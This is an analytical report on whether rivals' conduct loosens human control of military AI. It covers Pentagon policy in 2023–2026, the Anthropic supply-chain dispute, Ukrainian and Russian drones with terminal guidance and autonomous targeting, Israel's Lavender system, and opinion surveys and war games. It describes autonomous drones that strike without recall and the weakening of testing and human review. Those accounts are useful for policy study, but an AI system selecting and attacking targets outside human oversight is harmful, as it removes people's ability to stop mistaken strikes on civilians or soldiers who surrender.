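Hicks's argument for Replicator was about China's strength. It did not depend on believing that China's drones would fire without permission, and she said that year that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. The programme sped up buying but did not change who had to approve an attack. The Pentagon had reissued Directive 3000.09 seven months before it announced Replicator, and the directive's requirements applied to Replicator's weapons too. The Pentagon also used "autonomous" loosely. One of the first weapons it chose, the Switchblade 600, is a flying bomb whose operator normally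 picks the target on a screen.

Replicator may still have added to the pressure to loosen human control. A military that buys thousands of drones to match a rival's numbers must either train thousands of operators or let each operator handle many drones. In November 2024 the Pentagon hired companies to write software that would let hundreds or thousands of uncrewed systems coordinate with one another. An operator who goes from controlling one drone to supervising fifty can check each one less closely, even if no rule changes. Matching China's numbers could therefore loosen American control even if China kept very strict control of its own drones.

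How much of this happened in practice is unclear. By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems and not thousands.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth ordered the whole military to become "AI-first" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

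In the terms of the two-state game, Hegseth was claiming that falling behind is worse than having accidents. That may be true of missile defence or of software that sorts invoices, but it is probably false of a strike on a fixed building. His sentence covers all of these, since the strategy applies to everything from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents for the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking a target.

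Hegseth referred several times to adversaries but named no country. He called military AI a race fuelled by American companies' rapid innovation, said the United States had a lead to build on, and wanted updates to reach troops "faster than the enemy can adapt". He did not argue that rivals give their machines more freedom or accept risks the United States would refuse.

The memo mainly affects the checks made before a system is used. Hegseth wrote that the department must "eliminate blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the policies that slow fielding. He could also have meant that the department should remove whatever delays testing, but the cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office fit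 the first reading better.

Two of his orders could reduce testing in practice. A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive the weapons testing that Congress has written into law. But only Pentagon policy requires the senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and the memo does not exclude them from the board's power, although Directive 3000.09 gives the power to waive them to the deputy secretary.

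Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. If testers need 90 days to examine a model properly, they will have to test less, automate more of the work or miss the deadline.

The strategy still calls for some evidence, from better simulations and constant experiments with troops, who would report problems within days. This approach might reveal faults in office software sooner than a long formal test would. But it is a poor substitute for formally testing a weapon whose worst failure might happen only once, against an enemy who is trying to cause it.

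The memo does not change who must approve an attack, but it requires the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so other rules might change later.

### The April doctrine and the June order

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 deals more directly with human control. According to Bloomberg, it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, which sounds like a human on the loop.

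What the new passage allows depends on what counts as an action. Software initiates an action when it turns a camera toward a suspicious truck and also when it fires a missile at the truck, but few people would object to the camera. Doctrine guides how forces plan and fight but does not by itself authorise a weapon. Directive 3000.09 already allows supervised autonomous weapons, usually after senior review, so the new passage may describe something the rules already permitted. It would still matter, because officers train and plan from doctrine, and some had wrongly believed that a human had to approve every attack.

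It is not clear whether a rival's conduct had anything to do with the passage.

NSPM-11, the presidential order to update Directive 3000.09, came two months later. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that Donald Trump was directing the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Speed was therefore a stated aim, but that does not show that the order cited a rival's looser control.

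A revision could shorten the senior reviews or extend them to the decision-support software that the directive now seems to leave out. Until a new text is public, the order to update the directive is evidence that the White House wanted the rule changed, but not that human control has become looser.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his January memo, Hegseth also told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, because he wanted models without supplier restrictions on lawful military uses. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, would not agree. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's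 opinion.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The department also barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

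The government's main public argument was that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeals court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepted that a company may decline the government's business but argued that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

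Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly on grounds of reliability. Amodei said in February that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its views and had broken the required procedures. Anthropic also said the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while wanting the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

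Thayer's argument is strongest where the military cannot easily replace a supplier. If Claude were built into a targeting system in the middle of a war, a company that could forbid a lawful mission would have real power. The argument is weaker as a defence of the designation, because the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without also restricting what other contractors bought.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon acted under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In August she ruled against the designation at issue in that case, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

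In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, noting that the country was in "an active military conflict". It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

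Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation remains in force. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

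None of these arguments depends on what China or Russia lets its machines do. The April ruling mentioned a war, but the judges were worried about interfering with military supplies, and they would have had the same worry if Iran required a human to approve every shot.

The dispute affects oversight because Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons. A contract for "any lawful use" removes the supplier's limit and leaves only the government's own rules, so loosening those rules will now matter more.

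### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the Pentagon's directive into law while the Pentagon was supposed to be rewriting it. The committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority took most of the text on autonomy from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

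The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail. Humans would be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it, and take manual control if jamming or a fault disrupted it. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would test it in realistic conditions and keep a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. No AI system could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

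The register might be the most useful of these in the long run, because after an accident investigators could check whether the same software had nearly caused one before.

The bill's text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, requires supervision and the ability to intervene only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". An engineer who designs a weapon with no radio link could argue that live supervision is not appropriate for that design. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and assigned the operational testing office to check that they work. The Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

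A bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) bases the amount of human judgement a system needs on the risk its failure would pose to human life. It sorts systems into two levels, one for little or no risk and one for moderate to high risk. This is more precise than Hegseth's memo, which applies a single trade-off between speed and risk to everything.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill describes an "axis of aggressors including China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea" and the most dangerous environment since the Second World War. The same summary lists the new limits on autonomous weapons. Senators evidently thought they could face dangerous rivals and still require human judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a threatening rival forces everyone to loosen control.

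If the provisions became law, they would also limit the January memo. The Barrier Removal Board may waive only requirements that are not in a statute, so it could no longer waive the review process unless Congress allowed it. A new version of the directive would also have to comply with the law.

On 14 July a motion to begin debating the bill in the Senate failed, winning 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending, wrote on 18 September that negotiators from the two chambers would next try to agree on a single text, and that the Senate might enter those talks with only its committee's draft. It is not yet clear whether the provisions on autonomous weapons have survived.

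### What caused the changes

| Decision | Rival cited | What officials cited about the rival | Effect on American rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI report, 2021 | China and Russia | Speed, weaker procedures and likely cheating | No loosening; a firmer nuclear promise followed in 2022 |
| Replicator, 2023 | China | Numbers | None on who approves an attack |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | Unnamed adversaries | Speed | Weaker checks before use; "any lawful use" contracts |
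| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor |
| Presidential order, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Required an update of Directive 3000.09 |
| Action against Anthropic, 2026 | None in the main public arguments | Nothing | Rejects a supplier's limits |
| Senate bill, June 2026 | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | General threat | Would put human judgement and reviews into law |

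The commission complained about rivals' procedures but wanted to keep American ones, while Hegseth weakened checks without mentioning any rival's procedures. This suggests that rivals' looser control was not the main cause of looser American rules. If it had been, the officials who complained about it most should have loosened the rules most.

The public record gives somewhat better support to a broader claim, that rivalry probably helped to weaken the checks before use, even without a belief that the rival had weakened its own. Hegseth's demand for speed makes little sense without competitors. If there had been none, he might still have wanted easier data sharing and an end to suppliers' restrictions, but he would have found it harder to justify putting a model into use within 30 days.

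Domestic politics explains some of the rest. Hegseth set out the "any lawful use" policy in a passage that also attacked "utopian idealism" and diversity programmes, and officials defended the cuts to the testing office as a way to save money. China was the main rival in both 2023 and 2026, but by 2026 the Pentagon had new leaders and could buy much better AI models. China's forces had also improved, so the timing does not show how much each of these changes contributed.

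It also seems odd for the leader in a race to cut corners. Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues, the state that is behind has the stronger temptation to do so. He may simply have thought that the risks were small.

Many people in Washington believe that rivals are less restrained. The summary above Schogol's June 2026 article states as fact that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans with AI. The article supports this with Ross Coffman's claim, made without evidence, that they and others are aiming to do so. Yet nobody in the article argues that the United States should therefore do the same. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said that what matters is whether commanders keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". In this article, the belief that rivals accept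 more risk appears alongside support for human control.

Such a belief could still influence policy without appearing in public documents. Officials may take it for granted or state it only in classified papers, and Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex. The records of the Barrier Removal Board would be better evidence than more speeches. If the board waived a drone's test because a Chinese equivalent had entered service without one, rather than because the contractor was late, the fourth premise would have a clear American example.

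## How jamming and wartime need drive autonomy in Ukraine, Russia and Israel

Officials in Washington argue about rivals mostly with a future war in mind, but Ukraine and Russia are already fighting with drones, and both armies have handed part of the pilot's job to software since 2024. If looser control on one side leads the other to loosen its own, the effect should be visible in this war. But both armies also had more immediate reasons to automate. The main one is that a drone's radio link tends to fail just before the drone reaches its target.

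### How a drone finishes an attack alone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone, the usual small strike drone in Ukraine, sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. A jammer drowns out this link with strong signals on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, reports that portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. A truck can turn off the road in that time, and the pilot cannot steer the drone after it because the link is jammed.

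Terminal guidance solves this problem by letting the drone fly the last stretch itself. The pilot brings the drone within sight of the target and marks the target on the screen. A small onboard computer then finds the marked object in each camera image and steers toward it, even if the link fails. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software can now recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, so a pilot can lock on well outside the jammer's reach.

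The pilot has still chosen the target, so American policy would normally class such a drone as semi-autonomous. But if a soldier surrenders or a bus pulls up during those last 11 seconds, nobody can call the drone off.

Hills and buildings block radio signals, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A vehicle driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so pilots would want some automated help even against an enemy without jammers.

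CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. It also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so the software helps novices much more. These figures come partly from companies that sell the software, and they count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success.

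Even if the true gain is half as big, either army would want terminal guidance no matter how strictly the other controlled its drones. In the two-state game, G is large and c rises only a little, because a human still picks the target.

### What Ukraine and Russia had fielded by late 2026

Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which would have been about a million, Breaking Defense reported in March of that year. Ukraine had published no target, and it is unclear how close it came. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found in 2025 that neither Ukraine nor Russia was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says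 the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that crews still flew drones by hand for most of the flight, while AI recognised objects and steered the final stretch. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the same arrangement "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One of the more advanced Ukrainian drones, the Bumblebee, can complete its dive after losing contact with its pilot, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*. Its maker is backed by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the American commission that opposed a ban on autonomous weapons.

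Russia has made terminal guidance standard on a very cheap drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes the Molniya, which civilian engineers and volunteers first built in garages from foam and plywood. The early version reportedly cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, an older Russian exploding drone. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version and 400 Lancets. The Molniya's software follows whatever high-contrast moving object the operator has locked onto and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Bondar calls this approach a pragmatic response to electronic warfare rather than an ambition for full autonomy.

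Another Russian drone, the V2U, is much more autonomous. It carries an Nvidia computer and software that can reportedly search for vehicles, buildings and people and select one to attack. Ukrainians who took apart V2Us in June and July 2025 found mobile network modems, which an operator could have used to communicate with the drone. The V2Us they recovered in October and November had no communications equipment. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

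The missing modem means that nobody could intervene after launch, but it does not show how widely the drone may search or what targets its crew allowed. Bondar also describes a reported attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then struck. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator might have taken part in the attack. It is also unclear how many V2Us Russia has used.

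Claims of autonomy can be exaggerated too. Russian reports credited an upgraded Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that a human appeared to have steered the final approach.

### What officials say about human approval

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that AI was a matter of survival and that "we need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making", but added that Ukraine was not trying to reach 100 percent autonomy (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions, but Tsvok later told Reuters he expected that machines might eventually outpace people, whose presence would then slow decisions down (Hunder, in *Ukraine’s defense AI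 chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). By October, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

Ukraine's written rules are stricter than these forecasts. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported in August 2026 that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so the prohibition may be easy to change.

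Ukrainian practice may already have gone beyond the rules. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions in 2024, on the principle that "everything it sees will be killed". He said crews who later inspected the area with ordinary drones found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence that the test took place.

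Russian officials have said less publicly about who approves an attack, beyond the diplomatic position that each state should choose its own form of human control. In March 2026 the Russian government published a draft AI law with rules on risk and liability. The draft exempts defence and security, so it would not change the military's threshold for delegating decisions to machines.

### Whether either side was following the other

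The Ukrainian and Russian armies have copied each other's drones. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's journal, argues that Ukraine turned to drones because Russia outnumbered it, "forcing Moscow to follow suit". But there is little sign that either army has followed the other in permitting drones to be used without a human.

The dates make direct imitation unlikely. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine tested drones with no operator about a year before the modems disappeared from the V2U, so Ukraine was not copying that drone. Russia probably did not copy the Ukrainian test either, because the test became public only in June 2026, about seven months after Ukrainians found V2Us without modems. Russian intelligence could have learned of the test earlier, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

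Tsvok's reasons are also evidence against imitation. He cites Russia's speed, greater resources and jamming, and doesn't argue that Ukraine should drop human approval because Russia has. But an official who depends on Western money and weapons would have good reason not to make that argument, so its absence is weaker evidence than the dates.

Ukraine and Russia both face heavy jamming, and both have adopted terminal guidance. A shortage of soldiers affects Ukraine more than Russia and best explains why Ukraine wants robots to replace infantry. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled all of the machines remotely. Replacing soldiers with robots therefore does not by itself remove human approval.

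The shortage of drone crews creates some pressure to remove human oversight later. According to CSIS, a single FPV drone strike can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. If a drone costs a few hundred dollars, crews soon become scarcer than drones, which is a reason to let software do more of the work regardless of how much the enemy lets its own machines do.

None of these pressures fully explains the V2U, a Russian drone that nobody can recall once it is sent out. Ukraine faces jamming too, but officially still requires a human check. The simplest explanation is that jamming gave Russia a reason to remove the drone's link to its operator, and Russia was willing to do so because it tolerates more mistakes. This is some of the better evidence for the first premise, that states' thresholds differ in practice, though the Chasiv Yar test, if it happened, narrows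 the difference.

Russia has also worked hard to keep its pilots connected to their drones. It was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal that can be jammed. After losing access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026, it turned to drones that relay signals to one another, The Strategist reported. A Ukrainian specialist quoted by Euromaidan Press judged fibre optics "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. The cable is heavy and shortens the drone's flight, so it cannot replace terminal guidance everywhere. Even so, Russia's use of it is some evidence that its army cares about human control.

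The argument that a rival's looser control demands a response is easier to find in Washington. In June 2026 CSIS said Russia was developing the V2U "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". It urged the United States to start experimenting with autonomy because the country could not match Russia's rate of learning "by deliberating". But it recommended trying these systems in American training and exercises, and did not propose deploying a copy of the V2U.

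### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Hamas had no comparable AI for Israel to imitate, so any loosening of human review during Israel's war in Gaza must have had another cause.

In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, Abraham (2024) described software that marked Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Democracy Now!, it marked as many as 37,000 people. Unnamed Israeli sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the software's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

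The Israeli military, the IDF, gave the Guardian a very different account. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that no AI system identified terrorist operatives, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF later called it "completely false" that Lavender and a second tool, Habsora, selected targets autonomously.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing its directives, while Abraham's sources were describing what officers did under pressure. An army can require an independent examination that its officers rush through. Abraham also reported that humans approved the strikes, so denying that the software acted autonomously does not rebut the claim about 20-second reviews. But the accounts contradict each other on whether software identified people as militants. Outsiders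 have not been able to check the review times, which may not have been typical of the whole war.

If the sources are right, the cause was demand for targets. "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets," an intelligence officer said in an account published by Ynetnews. Reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. Not every name led to a strike, but that difference might make commanders in a hurry see careful review as an obstacle.

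Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* says the programme aimed to remove the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence, an idea that predated the war. In 2021 the man Abraham identified as commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name about combining human and artificial intelligence. The technology and the ambition therefore already existed when the attack of 7 October 2023 made the need urgent.

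Hamas's brutality may have made Israeli officers more willing to accept civilian deaths. That would be a reaction to an enemy's lack of restraint, not to its use of machines, and the military publicly said that it followed the law "contrary to Hamas". The case shows that a state can reduce human review without a rival to imitate, though imitation may still happen elsewhere.

### Pressure from weapons and pressure from looser control

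A rival's weapons and tactics can push a state to automate even if the rival is no more willing to delegate to machines. Even if a Russian officer personally approved every drone strike and every use of a jammer, Ukrainian pilots would still lose their links in the last 300 metres and want terminal guidance. Ukraine has likewise put AI guidance on its interceptors because Russia's new jet-powered drones are fast, whether or not a human is controlling them.

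The two kinds of pressure combine if doing without pilots lets an attacker launch more drones at once. The attacker's looser control then contributes to the defender's response, but only by making the attack larger. The defender would respond the same way if the attacker had trained more pilots. It might also automate only its defences against drones and keep human approval for attacks on people.

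Several observations would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Evidence | Favours weapons and wartime need | Favours the rival's looser control |
|---|---|---|
| Where autonomy spreads | First where jamming is heaviest or crews are scarcest | Also on quiet fronts, after news of the rival's autonomous drones |
| What happens when a link improves | Pilots take back control | Drones keep attacking without approval |
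| Which targets come first | Fast drones and missiles | Whatever the rival's machines attack, including people |
| Reasons in internal orders | Lost links, staff shortages, speed | The rival's rules or its lack of them |
| Reaction if the rival restores human approval | Little change while its weapons stay the same | Pressure to restore it on one's own side too |

So far the evidence from Ukraine mostly fits the middle column, though the V2U could change that. If Ukraine dropped its verification rule only for interceptors, because Russian drones had become too fast for people to check, it would be responding to Russia's weapons. If it dropped the rule for drones that hunt soldiers and cited the V2U as the reason, that would be the clearest case yet of one state loosening control because another had.

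## What surveys and war games show about reactions to a rival's autonomy

Researchers can tell some people that a rival is building autonomous weapons, tell others nothing about rivals, and compare the answers. This comes closer to isolating the effect of a rival's choices than studying the war in Ukraine does, because no one can observe what either army would have done if the other had kept tighter control of its drones.

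### When others are building the weapons

Michael Horowitz published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2016. He put four questions to 1,043 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study for the US Air Force, summarises the results. Fear that other countries or non-state groups were developing autonomous weapons made people significantly more supportive of developing them. So did the belief that American troops needed the weapons for protection.

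In Horowitz's survey, 48 percent of people given no added context opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reports these figures in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She criticised Horowitz for giving people only reasons to like the weapons. He never described one that malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he was testing how firm the opposition was, and strongly suspected that bad news about the weapons would increase it. He also accepted that his respondents were not a representative sample and that people who know little about a subject may not have settled opinions.

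Carpenter mainly asked whether the public conscience forbids these weapons, but her objection also applies to the claim about rivals. Horowitz's respondents heard about one part of the two-state game, the danger of falling behind, but not about the harm from accidents. A voter who learns that China's drones choose their own targets might also learn that one of them sank a fishing boat by accident.

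A more recent poll shows how large the effect might be. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of his AI commission. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was developing them. Although the headline names China, Axios describes the result as applying to any other country.

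That is a substantial change, but it is smaller than the one Horowitz described when he discussed his results with students in 2018. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that once people heard adversaries had the technology, their moral qualms "go away". In the Gallup poll, nearly half of respondents still did not support the weapons.

These comparisons may also understate how much rivals matter, because many people already suspect rivals and so learn little from a question that mentions another country's weapons. In the same survey, Gallup found that 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

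Whether fear of an unscrupulous rival causes the effect is less clear. In a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them, but also when they learned that allies were. *AI on the Battlefield?*, the paper reporting the study, interprets the results as showing that security concerns can override opposition to the weapons. The result for allies fits that interpretation poorly, since few Americans fear their allies' weapons. People may find a weapon more acceptable, or more inevitable, when other countries are building it. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit military AI.

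Most of these questions were about developing weapons, which the public distinguishes from using them. In February 2026, ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, found that 21 percent of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent preferred to research them without deploying them. Yet 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop them to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. An official could win support for a research budget by citing a rival and still find little support for letting the weapons fire without approval.

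The evidence is thinner outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, but the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall, although those in Ipsos's 2018 poll had been about as opposed as people elsewhere. The experiment did not test how people react to an enemy's use of autonomous weapons.

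### When the enemy is already using them

A survey in the RAND study did test this. By 2018 the team had collected 2,047 responses on Mechanical Turk and kept 1,586 after removing those that looked careless. The survey asked whether the US military could ethically use autonomous weapons when the enemy was winning a battle. If the enemy was winning without such weapons, 40 percent agreed that it could and 36 percent disagreed. If the enemy was winning with them, 67 percent agreed and 13 percent disagreed.

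On another question, which did not mention the enemy succeeding, only about 17 percent accepted missiles that search for and destroy targets without human authorisation. The questions describe different weapons, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the prospect of losing raised acceptance by about 23 percentage points and the enemy's use of autonomous weapons raised it by another 27.

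Morgan and colleagues interpret the second increase as a basic pattern of escalation, in which one side feels justified in crossing a line once the other has crossed it. The increase is the best survey evidence for the fourth premise, that a rival's looser control leads others to follow. Yet an enemy that is winning with autonomous weapons may seem to be winning because of them. Some respondents may have thought that the enemy had given up its right to American restraint and others that the weapons evidently worked, and the survey cannot separate these reasons.

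The respondents were also whiter, more educated and more often Democrats than the country as a whole. Fifty-three percent wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons. This is consistent with accepting the use of such weapons against an enemy that has them, as in the first version of the two-state game.

The RAND team also interviewed 29 experts, most of them specialists in AI, China or Russia. Several said Russia cared far more about catching up with the United States than about ethics. But the experts doubted that Russia would take humans out of the loop entirely, and one suggested it did not trust its technology enough to do so. Russia's V2U drone has since cast doubt on their prediction.

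One scenario the team prepared for the interviews closely resembled Robert Work's worry. An enemy's armed ground robots fire freely, while American robots wait for human permission and suffer heavy damage. The experts were to consider the risks of changing the software so that the American robots no longer had to wait. The team did not tally the responses to its scenarios.

The Air Force wanted to know whether ethical limits gave any of the three countries a weakness that a rival could exploit. Morgan and colleagues found no specific weakness. They thought China and Russia might worry even more than other countries about unpredictable weapons, because both prefer centralised control. They still recommended that American forces be able, within the law of war, to match an adversary that starts using fully autonomous weapons. Under this advice, human approval would remain the norm until an adversary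 used such weapons.

### What American officers trust

Public opinion influences budgets and treaties, but officers choose the settings on weapons. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer rated nine scenarios drawn at random from thousands of possible combinations of features. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

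The officers had doubts about working with AI in a war against a near-peer adversary. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. He does not list a rival's adoption of AI as an influence, but this is only weak evidence that it has no effect. The officers were all considering a war with a strong adversary and might have been stricter about using AI against a weaker one.

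Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve weapons they do not trust. A rival's conduct could affect officers' approval more than their trust. An officer who thinks a drone is unreliable has no reason to trust it more because China has a similar one, but might still approve its use rather than lose.

### Machines and escalation in war games

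Unlike survey respondents, who make a single choice, players in a war game have to deal with the enemy's response. Yuna Wong and her colleagues at RAND ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had autonomous systems.

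In the war game, China left many decisions to AI but relied mostly on crewed ships and submarines, according to an article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation. The United States and Japan left most decisions to people but sent more uncrewed machines to the front.

During exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the allies made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched. It then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the Americans and failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with casualties. China then declared victory.

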